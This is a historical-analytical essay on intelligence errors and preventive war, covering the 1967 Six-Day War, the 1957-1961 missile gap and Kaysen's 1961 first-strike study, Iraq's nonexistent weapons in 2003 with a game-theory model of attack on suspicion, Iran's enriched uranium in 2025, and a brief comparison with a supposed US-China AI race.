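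The CIA analysts thought it more likely that the Soviets disbelieved the story or had made it up. They suggested that Moscow expected some kind of Israeli reprisal and exaggerated the danger, either to make Egypt commit to defending Syria or to frighten the Syrians into behaving more carefully. Moscow had already accused Israel of concentrating troops on the Syrian border in October 1966, and a UN investigation did not support the charge. Egypt and Syria signed their pact about three weeks after that accusation, which was what Moscow wanted. A Soviet newspaper repeated the accusation in February 1967. The analysts also thought Israel might have started the May rumour itself, hoping that Moscow would restrain Syria.

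In *Too Little, Too Late* (2011), Ginor and Gideon Remez argue that Moscow planned to provoke Israel into a preemptive strike, which would justify a massive Soviet intervention in support of an Egyptian and Syrian counteroffensive. A CIA report from June 1967 offers some support. It quotes an unnamed mid-level Soviet official as saying that Moscow had encouraged Arab hostility to Israel to create another trouble spot for the United States besides Vietnam. Parker doubted that this official was close enough to the leadership to know. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the June 1967 Six Day War* rejects the idea that Moscow intended to start a war.

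Egyptian minutes of Badran's visit are also evidence against a Soviet plan for war. On 26 May the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, told Badran that Egypt had already won politically and militarily, and asked what more it wanted. Badran answered, "Nothing". The Soviets refused some of the weapons Egypt asked for and sped up deliveries of others, but only to July and August, too late for a war in June. Brezhnev complained that Egypt had closed the straits without telling Moscow first.

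It is unclear from this evidence whether Moscow believed its own report. It could have invented the threat to deter Israel and then been alarmed by the result. But Soviet officials had made the same charge twice before without good evidence, so at best they were careless about whether it was true.

### What Johnson heard and what Israel feared

*Getting it Right* (Robarge, 2005) recounts that President Lyndon Johnson asked the CIA for an assessment on 23 May and received it within four hours. Analysts told him that Israel could defend itself against simultaneous Arab attacks on all fronts, or hold three fronts while mounting a major offensive on the fourth. Two days later, Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, sent Washington an estimate that the Israeli military was badly outgunned. CIA analysts did not believe Mossad was telling its own government the same thing. They said the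 estimate was probably a gambit to obtain arms, public commitments and approval for Israeli military action.

The CIA's *Military Capabilities of Israel and the Arab States*, issued on 26 May 1967, estimated that Israel would control the air over Sinai within 24 hours if it struck first. If Egypt struck first, Israel would need two or three days and might lose up to half its air force. Striking first therefore gave Israel a large advantage, but the CIA expected Israel to win either way. On the same day, the Board of National Estimates called an Egyptian attempt at a military showdown "highly unlikely" and predicted that Nasser would try to keep what he had already gained. President Johnson told Abba Eban, the Israeli foreign minister, that if Egypt attacked, "you will whip hell out of them".

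The American ambassador in Tel Aviv, Walworth Barbour, met Israeli officials the next day and described the meeting in the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Israel to the Department of State* (1967). They told him they had intercepted Egyptian messages and expected a surprise air attack at any moment. Four Egyptian fighters had flown over Israel the day before, and the Israeli air force had failed to intercept them. Barbour replied that American intelligence indicated otherwise, but he could not persuade them. He thought their fear was "evidently sincere". Mossad may have exaggerated Arab strength for effect while other Israelis genuinely feared an air raid.

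The two governments disagreed about how likely an attack was and what would happen if Israel waited and was attacked. Washington thought Israel would still win, but in a longer and bloodier war. The officials Barbour met thought Israel would be unable to hit back and would probably be lost, so even a small chance of attack could seem reason enough to strike.

Meir Amit, the head of Mossad, was more confident when he met Richard Helms, the CIA director, in Washington on 1 June. Helms's memorandum to Johnson (CIA, 1967) remained secret until March 2026. Amit expected Israel to win in three to four weeks with about 4,000 military losses, and did not want American troops. Helms told Johnson that Amit thought Israel would decide to strike, and that the recall of Amit and the Israeli ambassador was an ominous sign.

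In *Who Would Win a War*, Ginsburgh (1967), who served on the National Security Council staff, reported on 3 June that delay was not making an Israeli victory less likely. He estimated that a week's wait had added about a day to the time Israel would need to reach the Suez Canal and perhaps 5–10% to its casualties. He concluded that Israel was worried mainly about its political and diplomatic position. Israel then captured all of Sinai in about four days, so even the optimists had underestimated Israel.

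### Whether the strike was preemptive

Israel's cabinet postponed military action on 28 May to give diplomacy more time. It decided on 3 June to attack, and two days later its air force surprised Egypt, which had mobilised in May against an Israeli attack that was not coming. Nasser later blamed his lack of readiness on American indications that Washington would try to restrain Israel. Israel at first announced that Egypt had started the fighting, but the CIA soon established that Israel had fired first.

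Israel had some evidence that Egypt might strike. Amer had drawn up a plan, Operation Dawn, to bomb Israeli airfields, ports, cities and the nuclear centre at Dimona before a ground attack. Amit told Helms that Israel knew the targets and bombing instructions given to Egyptian air units. Helms recorded this in *Views of General Meir Amit, Head of the Israel Intelligence Service* (1967), and also Amit's opinion that a surprise raid on Dimona or the airfields was "very possible" if Israel continued to do nothing.

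Nasser did not approve Operation Dawn. According to an opinion piece on the History News Network, Egypt would have attacked if Johnson had not passed Israel's suspicions to Moscow, which told Nasser to cancel. Moscow did write to Nasser on 26 May urging him to avoid war, and by Brezhnev's account Nasser promised not to start one. Whether he had been about to attack is much less certain. If he had been, the Israelis who met Barbour were right and American intelligence was wrong, even though no attack came.

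The timing of Israel's decisions suggests another motive. In *Your Conversation with the Israeli Foreign Minister*, Rusk (1967), the US secretary of state, told Johnson that Israel had been ready to strike on 23 May, the day after Nasser closed the straits. Barbour, on Rusk's instructions, held the Israelis back by mentioning a British idea for an international naval force to protect shipping. Such a force could have reopened the straits but could not have stopped an air raid, so the idea would have done little for a government that expected to be bombed within hours. Eban told Rusk that he would not press the warning of an imminent attack, and that the telegram conveying it would have read differently had he been in Israel.

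Amit gave Helms several reasons for war that did not depend on an Egyptian attack. He thought Nasser would not invade for the moment and would prefer to provoke Israel into firing first. But Israel could not send its reservists home while 82,000 Egyptian troops stayed in Sinai, and crops were waiting to be harvested. He called the straits a pretext for Nasser's attempt to dominate the Middle East, and predicted that other states would follow Jordan in coming to terms with him. The Board of National Estimates agreed that if Israel accepted the closure of the straits, this would encourage its neighbours to try more dangerous things. On this view, Israel fought to restore deterrence.

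Egypt was only partly bluffing. It would fight if attacked, and Nasser had said it would then aim to destroy Israel, but most of the evidence suggests that he did not mean to attack first. Some Israelis argued that Egypt's closure of the Straits of Tiran was itself an act of aggression, which would make Israel's strike a response rather than a preemptive attack. On 29 May, lawyers at the US State Department doubted that the closure justified the use of force.

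Reiter counts 1967, like 1914, among the few preemptive wars. The label fits Israel's attack on 5 June less well than it would have fitted one on 27 May, when officials in Tel Aviv expected bombers at any moment. By 5 June, Amit thought Egypt might strike from the air if Israel kept waiting, and the CIA's *The Current Focus of the Near East Crisis* (1967) described a growing Israeli belief that time was running out. Fear of a surprise raid still made striking first attractive, but Israel went to war mainly because its position would get worse if Nasser kept what he had won.

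## The missile gap of 1957–1961

Between 1957 and 1961 many American officials believed that the Soviet Union would soon have far more intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) than the United States, perhaps enough to destroy most American nuclear forces in a surprise attack. In early 1960 US intelligence agencies expected the Soviet Union to have 140 to 200 ICBM launchers by the middle of 1961, but it had only four. Like German leaders in 1914, the Americans feared a rival's future strength, but they did not attack, and they found out that they had overestimated it.

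### From bombers to missiles

The missile figures grew out of an earlier mistake about Soviet bombers. In July 1955 American attachés at a Moscow air show counted 28 long-range Bison bombers, and air force intelligence assumed that the Soviets had about twice that number. The 1956 National Intelligence Estimate, a joint forecast by the US intelligence agencies, allowed for 500 such bombers within four or five years. CIA economists then noticed that the tail numbers in photographs ran from 10 to 14 and from 20 to 24, with nothing in between. The factory was building bombers in batches of five, not ten as the air force had assumed.

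The bomber forecast was already in doubt when the Soviet Union announced its first successful ICBM test on 26 August 1957. On 4 October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American planners had calculated that the Soviets would need about 500 bombers to destroy their presumed targets. In a chapter that Bird and Bird reprint in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, the journalist Fred Kaplan argues that air force intelligence kept this number and simply changed "bombers" to "ICBMs". Even the CIA's sceptics shared this view of Soviet aims, so the estimate of Soviet capabilities was based on an assumption about Soviet intentions.

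### The forecasts and the real force

In December 1957 the agencies expected the Soviets to have up to ten prototype ICBMs ready sometime between mid-1958 and mid-1959. By August 1958, according to the encyclopaedia article *Missile gap*, they thought the Soviets could have 100 in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962. From early 1960 they forecast the number of launchers rather than missiles, since a missile cannot be fired without one. The table compares these forecasts with the number of launchers analysts later established.

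| | Joint forecast, February 1960 | Air force forecast, February 1960 | Joint estimate, June 1961 | Joint estimate, September 1961 | Actual launchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 35 | 35 | – | – | 4 |
| Mid-1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 50–100 | 10–25 (in September) | 4 |
| Mid-1962 | 250–350 | 385 | 100–200 | – | 38 |
| Mid-1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 150–300 | 75–125 | 91 |

The agencies disagreed most in August 1960, when the air force expected the Soviet Union to have 700 missiles in mid-1963, the CIA's director expected 400, and the army and navy expected 200. In June 1961 the army and navy put the current Soviet force at "a few", which was correct. Other analysts had long discounted their figures because both services competed with the air force for money and benefited from low estimates of the Soviet force.

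Greg Thielmann, in the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, blames part of the error on a faulty comparison. The early forecasts estimated how many missiles the Soviets could build, and critics compared that with how many the United States planned to build. In January 1960 the defence secretary, Thomas Gates, told Congress that the intelligence agencies were now estimating what the Soviets probably would do. Senators suspected that the administration had changed the method to make the gap disappear. Even the new forecast for mid-1961 was at least 35 times the number of missiles the Soviets actually had.

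Some evidence went against the forecast that the Soviets would have 100 ICBMs ready by 1960. By August 1958 the CIA had detected only six Soviet ICBM tests. Thomas Lanphier, who worked for the company that made the American Atlas missile, knew that a missile needed at least 20 tests before it was reliable. Because the Soviets could not have 100 ready by 1960 after so few tests, he concluded that the CIA had failed to detect some. The CIA slowly concluded instead that the forecast was wrong, but it had no better one to replace it.

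The U-2, a high-altitude spy plane, had photographed the main Soviet test sites but few of the places where the Soviets might deploy missiles. President Eisenhower stopped the flights over the Soviet Union for sixteen months at the height of the controversy, partly because of Soviet protests. The flights ended for good on 1 May 1960, when the Soviets shot down a U-2 on its way to photograph suspected missile bases. The lack of missiles in the photographs could therefore mean that there were few missiles or that the planes had not flown over them. Roland Inlow, a CIA analyst, calculated that a force of 500 missiles would take up to 500,000 construction workers, who would be hard to miss. Intelligence officers at Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bomber force, replied that the Soviets were hiding missiles in barn silos and medieval monasteries.

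### Boasts, budgets and the 1960 election

The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake. In February 1959 he announced that his country was mass-producing ICBMs, and he boasted that its factories turned them out "like sausages". He told his son that the number of missiles mattered less than whether Americans believed in Soviet power. In the JFK Library forum *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, the historian Timothy Naftali said that Khrushchev bluffed because he feared the Americans would exploit his weakness. Khrushchev had also chosen to be behind for a while, waiting for a better ICBM because his first was enormous and could not be kept fueled for long.

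His bluff suited the US air force, which could cite a large Soviet force to justify a larger American one. Air force officers leaked their figures to journalists and Democratic senators, and also gave them to the RAND Corporation, where Daniel Ellsberg was studying surprise attack. RAND's analysts checked whether their conclusions still held if the Soviets had only 150 or 250 missiles. According to Kaplan, almost none of them knew that the army and navy expected about 50. *Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022) quotes Ellsberg's memoir, in which he recalls that he and a colleague, both in their late twenties, did not join RAND's generous pension plan because they did not expect to live long enough to collect.

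John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on the missile gap in 1960, warning in August that "the missile lag looms larger and larger ahead". Eisenhower doubted that the gap existed, because he had asked an aide to find out what had become of the bomber gap. But he could not explain his doubts in public without revealing the U-2 flights and, later, the satellites. In his last State of the Union address, quoted in the blog post *Conflicting Opinions Regarding the Relative Strength of U.S. and Soviet Missiles*, he said the missile gap showed "every sign" of being a fiction.

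Air & Space Forces Magazine maintains that Kennedy knew there was no gap, because the CIA and the military had briefed him. Kaplan thinks Kennedy believed there was one. The briefings are weak evidence that he was lying, since the agencies were still forecasting hundreds of Soviet missiles that summer. The CIA later tried to limit its share of the blame. In its *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968), an official wrote that the estimates had contributed to the crisis but that the surge in Soviet rocketry had caused it.

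### What the satellites photographed

Corona, a secret American satellite programme, succeeded on its fourteenth attempt in August 1960. That mission brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights. In spring 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, reported that the gap was a hoax. By that summer the photographs supported him, which mattered because a single spy might be lying or misinformed. They showed that many suspected missile sites had no missiles and that others were still under construction.

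On 21 September 1961, the agencies cut their figure to between 10 and 25 launchers in *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61*, which the State Department's Office of the Historian has published. The estimate also explains why the analysts had become more confident. Soviet missile bases were large, fixed installations with their own railway spurs, and typically had eight launch pads in four pairs spaced three or four nautical miles apart. Each base took about two years to build, so satellites had many chances to photograph it. The pads also looked like those at the Soviet test range, so analysts knew what to look for. They had good coverage of just over half of the areas where missiles were most likely to be, and allowed for a few undetected bases in the rest.

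The air force disagreed again and estimated the mid-1961 Soviet force at about 50 launchers. One reason was that it thought the Soviet Union's aggressive foreign policy indicated "a substantial ICBM capability". Khrushchev was behaving aggressively partly to hide that he had no such capability.

Ellsberg recalled that the new estimate gave the Soviets exactly four ICBMs, against about forty American ones. The historian John Prados said at the JFK Library forum that the number four never appeared in a National Intelligence Estimate, and the published document confirms this. But Ellsberg's conclusion does not depend on the exact number. The Soviets could have built many more missiles in the three years since their first test, the only time when a first strike might have worked, but they chose not to. He thought this virtually demolished the belief that they were bent on conquest like Hitler.

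### More missiles but no attack

Belief in the gap sped up the American arms programme. Belfield suggests that it brought forward the building of large ICBM forces by about five years, though this is a guess about what would otherwise have happened. *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* adds that it contributed to the decision to put American missiles in Europe. The build-up continued after the error was discovered. When Kennedy asked his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, why the country needed 1,000 new Minuteman missiles, McNamara replied that he could not get the military chiefs to accept fewer. By then politics and rivalry between the services were enough to sustain the programme.

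Some Americans had argued for a preventive attack on the Soviet Union before the missile gap. In 1950, a year after the first Soviet atomic test, the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, suggested in a public speech starting a war to compel peace. The Truman administration disowned the speech. That September the air force suspended Orvil Anderson, the head of its Air War College, for saying that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites if ordered to. Eisenhower's government formally rejected preventive war in 1954. The missile gap later led to demands for more weapons rather than for a preventive attack.

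The United States could afford to outbuild its rival, an option German leaders thought they lacked in 1914. The false alarm also did some good, because some of the measures it prompted made war less likely by reducing the advantage of striking first. The air force dispersed its bombers and kept some of them in the air, and the navy put missiles on submarines.

### The first-strike study of 1961

The most detailed known proposal for an American first strike in these years came after American officials had learned that their country was ahead in missiles. Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, told the broadcaster WGBH that he and McNamara had concluded by February or March 1961 that the gap was in America's favour. In June Khrushchev demanded a settlement over West Berlin, a Western-held enclave inside East Germany, by the end of the year. American plans for defending access to the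 city began with small ground operations. If those failed, the plans called for an all-out nuclear attack that planners expected to kill 54% of the Soviet population.

Carl Kaysen, a White House adviser, proposed a less catastrophic option in *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961), a surprise raid on 88 targets: 46 bomber bases, 26 forward airfields and 16 aiming points at no more than eight missile sites. The first wave would hit the 62 targets at the bomber bases and missile sites. About a third of these were close enough to another target for one aircraft to bomb both, so 41 bombers would be enough. Kaysen added 14 to allow for losses on the way. The aircraft would fly in low at many different points and drop all their bombs within 15 minutes. He thought the raid might kill between 500,000 and a million people, and that the threat of further attacks might deter the Soviets from retaliating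 against cities.

He admitted that there might be more missile sites than he had counted, that the Soviets might move their bombers, and that their submarines might escape. Still, the plan was conceivable only because the Soviet force was small and American analysts were learning where it was. A raid of this size would have looked hopeless against the 140 to 200 launchers forecast earlier. Accurate intelligence had removed one reason for an American first strike, the fear of a disarming Soviet attack, but it had also made such a strike look more practical.

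Kaysen also worried about false alarms. During a long crisis, the United States might mistake some Soviet action for an attack and launch its bombers. It would have up to six hours to recall them, but they would then need about eight hours on the ground before they could fly again. Leaders might refuse to believe the alarm was false, because recalling the bombers would leave the country exposed while they were grounded.

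Kennedy took the idea of a limited first strike seriously enough to ask whether it was feasible. *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration* (Burr, 2001) describes Kennedy's meeting on 20 September with Thomas Power, the head of Strategic Air Command. Power advised that if nuclear war was inevitable, the United States should strike first once it had located the key Soviet weapons. He also doubted the new, lower count of Soviet missiles and feared a surprise attack. Kennedy did not respond to the advice. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff defended the existing war plan, and no limited option followed. Kennedy was by then exchanging private letters with Khrushchev in search of a settlement.

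### Gilpatric's speech and Cuba

On 17 October 1961 Khrushchev dropped his Berlin deadline. Four days later, with Kennedy's approval, Gilpatric announced in a speech that American nuclear forces could survive any Soviet attack and destroy the attacker. He hinted that the United States knew how few missiles the Soviets had. Kennedy wanted to show Khrushchev how important it was to negotiate over Berlin.

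Naftali argues that the speech helped cause the Cuban missile crisis a year later. Khrushchev's security policy depended on the Americans not discovering his weakness. Once they had, he told his colleagues that war was possible, and he set out to deter the United States by putting pressure on it around the world. He had many medium-range missiles, which could reach American cities from Cuba. Naftali believes that Kennedy might have done better to send the message privately, through his existing channel to Khrushchev. He calls the question an imponderable, and accepts that Khrushchev had other reasons for what he did in 1962.

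The sequence of events fits his argument, though some writers overstate it. Belfield describes the huge Soviet nuclear test of 30 October as part of the immediate response to the speech, but Khrushchev had announced it on 17 October, before Gilpatric spoke. A private warning would have left Khrushchev just as weak, and he would still have known that the Americans knew it, but it could have spared him the public humiliation.

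### The comparison with an AI race

Belfield fears that AI researchers will repeat Ellsberg's mistake. They may come to believe in an "AGI gap", the idea that a rival, most likely China, could be first to build AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks. They would then support a crash programme to beat an opponent that might not be racing. His other example of this mistake is the American atomic bomb project, which many scientists joined because they feared a German bomb, though Germany decided in 1942 not to pursue a full-scale programme.

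Readers of Belfield's essay objected that he was judging with hindsight and had picked cases that suited his argument. Governments have also underestimated their rivals, as when the United States expected the Soviets to need a decade to build an atomic bomb. Belfield replied that he had meant to offer a cautionary tale, not to show that most races are imaginary.

His comparison is strongest on whether both sides are in the same race. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* describes the United States as betting on the most advanced AI and China as making narrower investments in manufacturing and consumer products. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) likewise finds that talk of a race oversimplifies the two countries' aims. American analysts in the 1950s made a similar mistake when they assumed that Khrushchev wanted as many missiles as he could build.

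The two situations differ in other respects. Americans in 1957 thought they were behind, whereas Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that the United States would have the decisive advantage if everything came down to computing power and a race to AGI. Nobody in the West had seen a Soviet ICBM, but anyone can test a Chinese model once it is released. Futurism reports a Stanford finding that the best American model led by only 2.7% in March 2026. Unreleased models are harder to judge than missiles were, because a satellite can photograph a data centre but cannot count the copies of a model running inside or measure what they can do.

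## Attacks on suspected weapons programmes: Iraq in 2003 and Iran in 2025–2026

In 2002 American intelligence agencies again concluded that a rival had weapons it did not have. This time the United States attacked, invading Iraq in March 2003 with Britain and other allies and overthrowing Saddam Hussein. President George W. Bush's administration called its policy preemption, but the war was preventive, because American leaders feared what Iraq might do in later years. Israel and the United States attacked Iran in June 2025 and again from February 2026. Iran did have enriched uranium, but governments disagreed about what Iran intended to do with it.

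### The estimate and the search

The U.S. Intelligence Community's *Key Judgments* (2002) summarise the National Intelligence Estimate completed that October. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group searched the country for the suspected weapons and questioned captured officials. Its final head, Charles Duelfer, published the results in the *Comprehensive Report of the Special Advisor to the DCI on Iraq’s WMD* (2004).

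| | Estimate, October 2002 | Found after the invasion |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Iraq had restarted its programme and was likely to have a weapon by 2007–2009 (moderate confidence) | No attempt to restart after 1991 |
| Biological | Iraq had weapons (high confidence) and mobile factories | Stocks probably destroyed in 1991–92; no mobile factories |
| Chemical | Iraq had weapons (high confidence), probably 100 to 500 tonnes of agent | No substantial stocks; no credible sign of new production after 1991 |
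| Missiles | Some could fly further than the UN limit of 150 km | Correct |

The WMD Commission, a presidential commission led by former senator Charles Robb and judge Laurence Silberman, examined the errors in US intelligence on Iraq in its *Case Study*. It accepted that analysts had good reason to be suspicious. In November 1990 the intelligence agencies had thought Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. After the Gulf War of 1991 they learned that it had been much closer. Iraq then obstructed UN inspectors for years, and analysts were determined not to be fooled again. By 1997 they believed Iraq would need five to seven years to make enough material for a bomb, but they could not tell whether that period had already begun.

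### The aluminium tubes

In early 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy tubes of high-strength aluminium alloy. The CIA concluded that they were for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. Experts at the US Department of Energy thought they were for artillery rockets. The tubes had exactly the same dimensions and material as those in a rocket that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996.

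The army's rocket specialists sided with the CIA and called the tubes a poor choice for rockets. They later admitted to the WMD Commission that they had not known the specifications of the Iraqi rocket, the Italian one it was copied from, or comparable American ones. In September 2002 a CIA officer suggested getting the Italian rocket's specifications. The agency refused because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges.

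Iraq also wanted an oddly large number of tubes, enough for 100,000 to 150,000 centrifuges. The Energy Department pointed out that no country seeking a bomb had ever run so many. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, the CIA called this a cover story, so a denial would have counted as evidence of a nuclear programme just as a confession would.

The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented. It thought Iraq still wanted nuclear weapons but found no compelling evidence of a serious effort to build them. The Energy Department rejected the main evidence for a revived programme but still agreed that Iraq had one, relying on weaker signs such as reported attempts to buy uranium from Niger. Those reports were based on forged documents.

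### Curveball

The claim about mobile biological factories came almost entirely from an Iraqi chemical engineer whom American officials codenamed Curveball. German intelligence questioned him but would not let the Americans do so. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the Pentagon's human intelligence service passed on nearly 100 reports from him without checking whether he was reliable, which it considered the analysts' job.

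There were several warnings about the informant known as Curveball. An American who met him in May 2000 noticed that he was badly hungover and spoke excellent English, although his handlers had said he spoke none. In April 2002 another foreign service told the CIA that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators, though it still thought much of his story was true. Satellite pictures showed a wall across the path that the mobile factories he described were supposed to use. Analysts suggested that Iraq had put up the wall temporarily to deceive them.

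Curveball's story also affected judgments about Iraq's chemical weapons. A senior analyst told the commission that he and his colleagues had gradually been coming to believe that Iraq had few of them. They changed their minds because they reasoned that a country hiding biological weapons was probably hiding chemical ones too. Analysts also saw more activity at ammunition depots in 2002, but did not realise how many more pictures satellites were now taking of the depots. The CIA withdrew Curveball's reports in May 2004, more than a year after the invasion.

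### Saddam's ambiguity

Saddam had ordered the destruction of his undeclared weapons in July 1991, when UN inspections proved more intrusive than he expected. He told only a few people and kept no proper records, so Iraq could not later prove that it had disarmed. To get the UN to lift its economic sanctions, he had to convince the world that the weapons were gone. But he also believed that chemical weapons had saved Iraq in its war with Iran in the 1980s, and he did not want Iran to know that he no longer had them.

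Duelfer concluded that Saddam deliberately left it unclear whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. According to RFE/RL, Duelfer also found that Saddam's main aim was to deter Iran rather than threaten the United States. Iraqi officials sometimes obstructed inspectors even when they had nothing to hide, because a thorough inspection would have exposed Iraq's weakness. Saddam's generals were surprised when he told them in late 2002 that Iraq had no such weapons. Some did not believe him, because he had assured them that if they held out against an invasion for a week, he would "take over".

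Baliga and Sjöström's model of a small state that hides its strength describes Saddam's predicament. Doubt about Iraq's weapons might deter Iran but provoke the United States. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the American government became much less willing to tolerate a small risk of a terrible outcome, so a level of doubt that had been safe for Saddam in the 1990s no longer was.

This explanation is incomplete, because by early 2003 an American invasion was a far more immediate danger to Saddam than an Iranian one. In *Why Intelligence Fails*, Jervis (2010) called Saddam's conduct over the previous eighteen months literally suicidal and hard to explain whether or not he had weapons. Jervis faulted American and British analysts for not noticing how strange this conduct was.

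### Overconfident more than unreasonable

The commission called the estimate a major intelligence failure. It blamed analysts for treating a reasonable suspicion as a fact and for failing to tell policymakers how little evidence they had. In twelve years the agencies had not produced a single paper on whether Saddam might have destroyed his weapons.

Jervis agreed that the analysts made serious errors, but thought that correcting them would have made the estimate less certain without reversing it. Given Saddam's record, some of the evidence was easier to explain if he had weapons than if he did not. Even the intelligence services of countries that opposed the war believed he had them. Jervis also defended letting one doubtful report support another. Several weak reports can together make a strong case if each has some chance of being right, but not if they are all worthless.

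The commission found no evidence that the Bush administration pressed the agencies into their conclusions, though many people believe it did. Analysts told the commission that they had not changed their judgments under pressure. Jervis argued that the agencies were capable of resisting, because they refused to supply evidence that Saddam was working with al-Qaeda even though the administration pushed hard for it. But he thought the political climate encouraged excessive certainty. An Energy Department analyst admitted to the commission that the department had not wanted to announce before the war that Iraq had no active nuclear programme.

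The evidence of political influence on the intelligence is strongest for the last months before the war. UN inspectors returned in late 2002, found no forbidden weapons programmes and saw the aluminium tubes being made into rockets, yet neither American nor British intelligence reassessed its estimate. Jervis suspected that analysts had stopped looking hard because they knew the war would go ahead. When one official questioned the use of Curveball's claims, his superior replied that "this war's going to happen regardless of what Curveball said or didn't say".

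### Why a rational state might attack on suspicion

*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) uses Iraq as the main illustration of a model that explains how a state can reason soundly and still attack a rival that has no weapons programme. Fearon's account of the commitment problem takes a rival's growth in power as given. In Debs and Monteiro's model, the rival chooses whether to grow stronger by investing in weapons, and the other state may not see what it has chosen.

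The model has three steps, illustrated here with invented numbers. First, the suspected state decides whether to start a secret programme. It loses 2 by starting one and gains 12 if the programme succeeds. Next, its rival looks for evidence and decides whether to attack. An attack ends any programme, but the rival loses 5 and the suspected state loses 30. If the rival does not attack, any programme succeeds and the rival loses 20.

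If the rival can see everything the suspected state does, there is no war. The rival would attack any programme, because it would lose 5 by attacking and 20 by not attacking. The suspected state knows this and does not start a programme, so the rival has no reason to attack.

If the rival has only a 10% chance of detecting a programme and attacks only on proof, the suspected state will start one, because it gains 5.8 on average after paying for the programme and allowing for the chance of being caught. The rival therefore cannot always wait for proof. But if it always attacked, the suspected state would not waste money on a programme, and the attacks would be pointless.

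The only stable outcome is for both sides to act unpredictably. The suspected state starts a programme about 27% of the time. When the rival looks and finds nothing, it puts the chance of a hidden programme at 25%. It then loses 5 for certain if it attacks and 5 on average if it waits (a quarter of 20). Since the expected losses are equal, it has no reason to prefer either option, and with these numbers it attacks 74% of the time. Three in four of those attacks hit a state that has no programme, and the attacker knows these odds when it decides.

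Mistaken attacks are more common when the attacker loses less by going to war. If the rival loses 2 by attacking instead of 5, it is willing to attack when the chance of a programme is only 10%, and nine in ten attacks without proof are then mistaken. Debs and Monteiro also concluded that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely it is to be fought against states that are not arming. Better detection makes mistaken attacks less common. If the chance of discovery rises from 10% to 25%, a secret programme is no longer worth the risk, and the rival can wait.

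The model fits several facts about Iraq. An Iraqi nuclear weapon would have changed the balance of power in the Gulf, American intelligence had missed most of Iraq's earlier programme, and American leaders expected a quick victory. Officials claimed certainty in public, but according to the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money (2016), they privately treated uncertainty about Iraq's weapons as a reason for war in itself. Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, argued similarly when she warned against waiting for proof in the form of a mushroom cloud.

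The return of inspectors to Iraq fits the model less well. They improved the chance of detecting a weapons programme, which in the model should have made war less attractive, but the United States did not let them finish. Models of this kind may also predict too many wars. In the model in *Peaceful Uncertainty*, states estimate future shifts in power from past and present capabilities. Commitment problems still cause some wars, but uncertainty about how far power will shift makes such wars less common than standard models imply.

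### Whether the decision came before the intelligence

A different objection is that the Bush administration had already decided on war. *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate* records that senators asked for the estimate only in September 2002, when the debate over military action was under way. The agencies had never written such an estimate on Iraq's weapons before. Paul Pillar, the intelligence officer then responsible for the Middle East, argued in an article discussed in Duck of Minerva's *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis* (2012) that the campaign for war had begun before the estimate existed. Pfiffner found in *Intelligence and Decision Making before the War with Iraq* that Bush never asked a formal meeting of his cabinet or National Security Council whether to go to war.

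The administration also ignored intelligence that weighed against invading. In the October estimate, the agencies said that Iraq appeared to be avoiding terrorist attacks on the United States, but would probably attempt them if Saddam feared that an attack on his regime was imminent or unavoidable. *Issues for the US Intelligence Community* (Kerr, Wolfe and colleagues, 2005), a review by former intelligence officers, concluded that policymakers had heeded the agencies' mistaken analysis of Iraq's weapons and disregarded their better analysis of its politics.

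This shows that the October estimate did not cause the decision, but the belief in Iraqi weapons, which was years older, may still have mattered. American commanders took real precautions to protect their troops from chemical and biological attack, and officials were astonished when no weapons turned up. In *The mother of all post-mortems*, a review of Britain's official inquiry into the war, Jervis (2017) concluded that Bush and the British prime minister, Tony Blair, both thought Saddam would never change and that Iraq could therefore be disarmed only by removing him.

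A more cautious estimate might have mattered more to Congress than to Bush. *Superforecasting*, in a passage reproduced by Econlib (2015), suggests that a 60% or 70% chance that Saddam was making weapons would not have satisfied some members who wanted proof beyond reasonable doubt. Those odds would still have been enough for a president willing to attack at 25%. France and Germany shared much of the suspicion but opposed the war, so explaining the invasion requires both the mistaken belief and the American willingness to act on it.

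### Iran before the attacks of June 2025

According to the Arms Control Association, the Robb–Silberman commission warned in 2005 that American intelligence on Iran was not much better than it had been on Iraq. Twenty years later, information about Iran's uranium was far more solid. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, reported on 31 May 2025 that Iran had 408.6 kg enriched to 60%. Weapons normally use uranium enriched to about 90%, and reaching 60% takes most of the work needed to get to that level. By the agency's measure, Iran's stockpile was enough for nine bombs if enriched further.

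Iran's intentions were less clear. The IAEA found that Iran had carried out secret nuclear work as part of an organised programme until the early 2000s. The agency had no credible indications that such a programme still existed, but Iran had not answered its questions, and the agency could not confirm that all of Iran's nuclear activity was peaceful. On 12 June the agency's board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, to declare Iran in breach of its obligations.

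Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, had told the Senate in March that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not reauthorised the weapons programme he suspended in 2003. She also said that Iran's stock of enriched uranium was unprecedented for a state without nuclear weapons, and that Iranians were discussing a bomb more openly than before.

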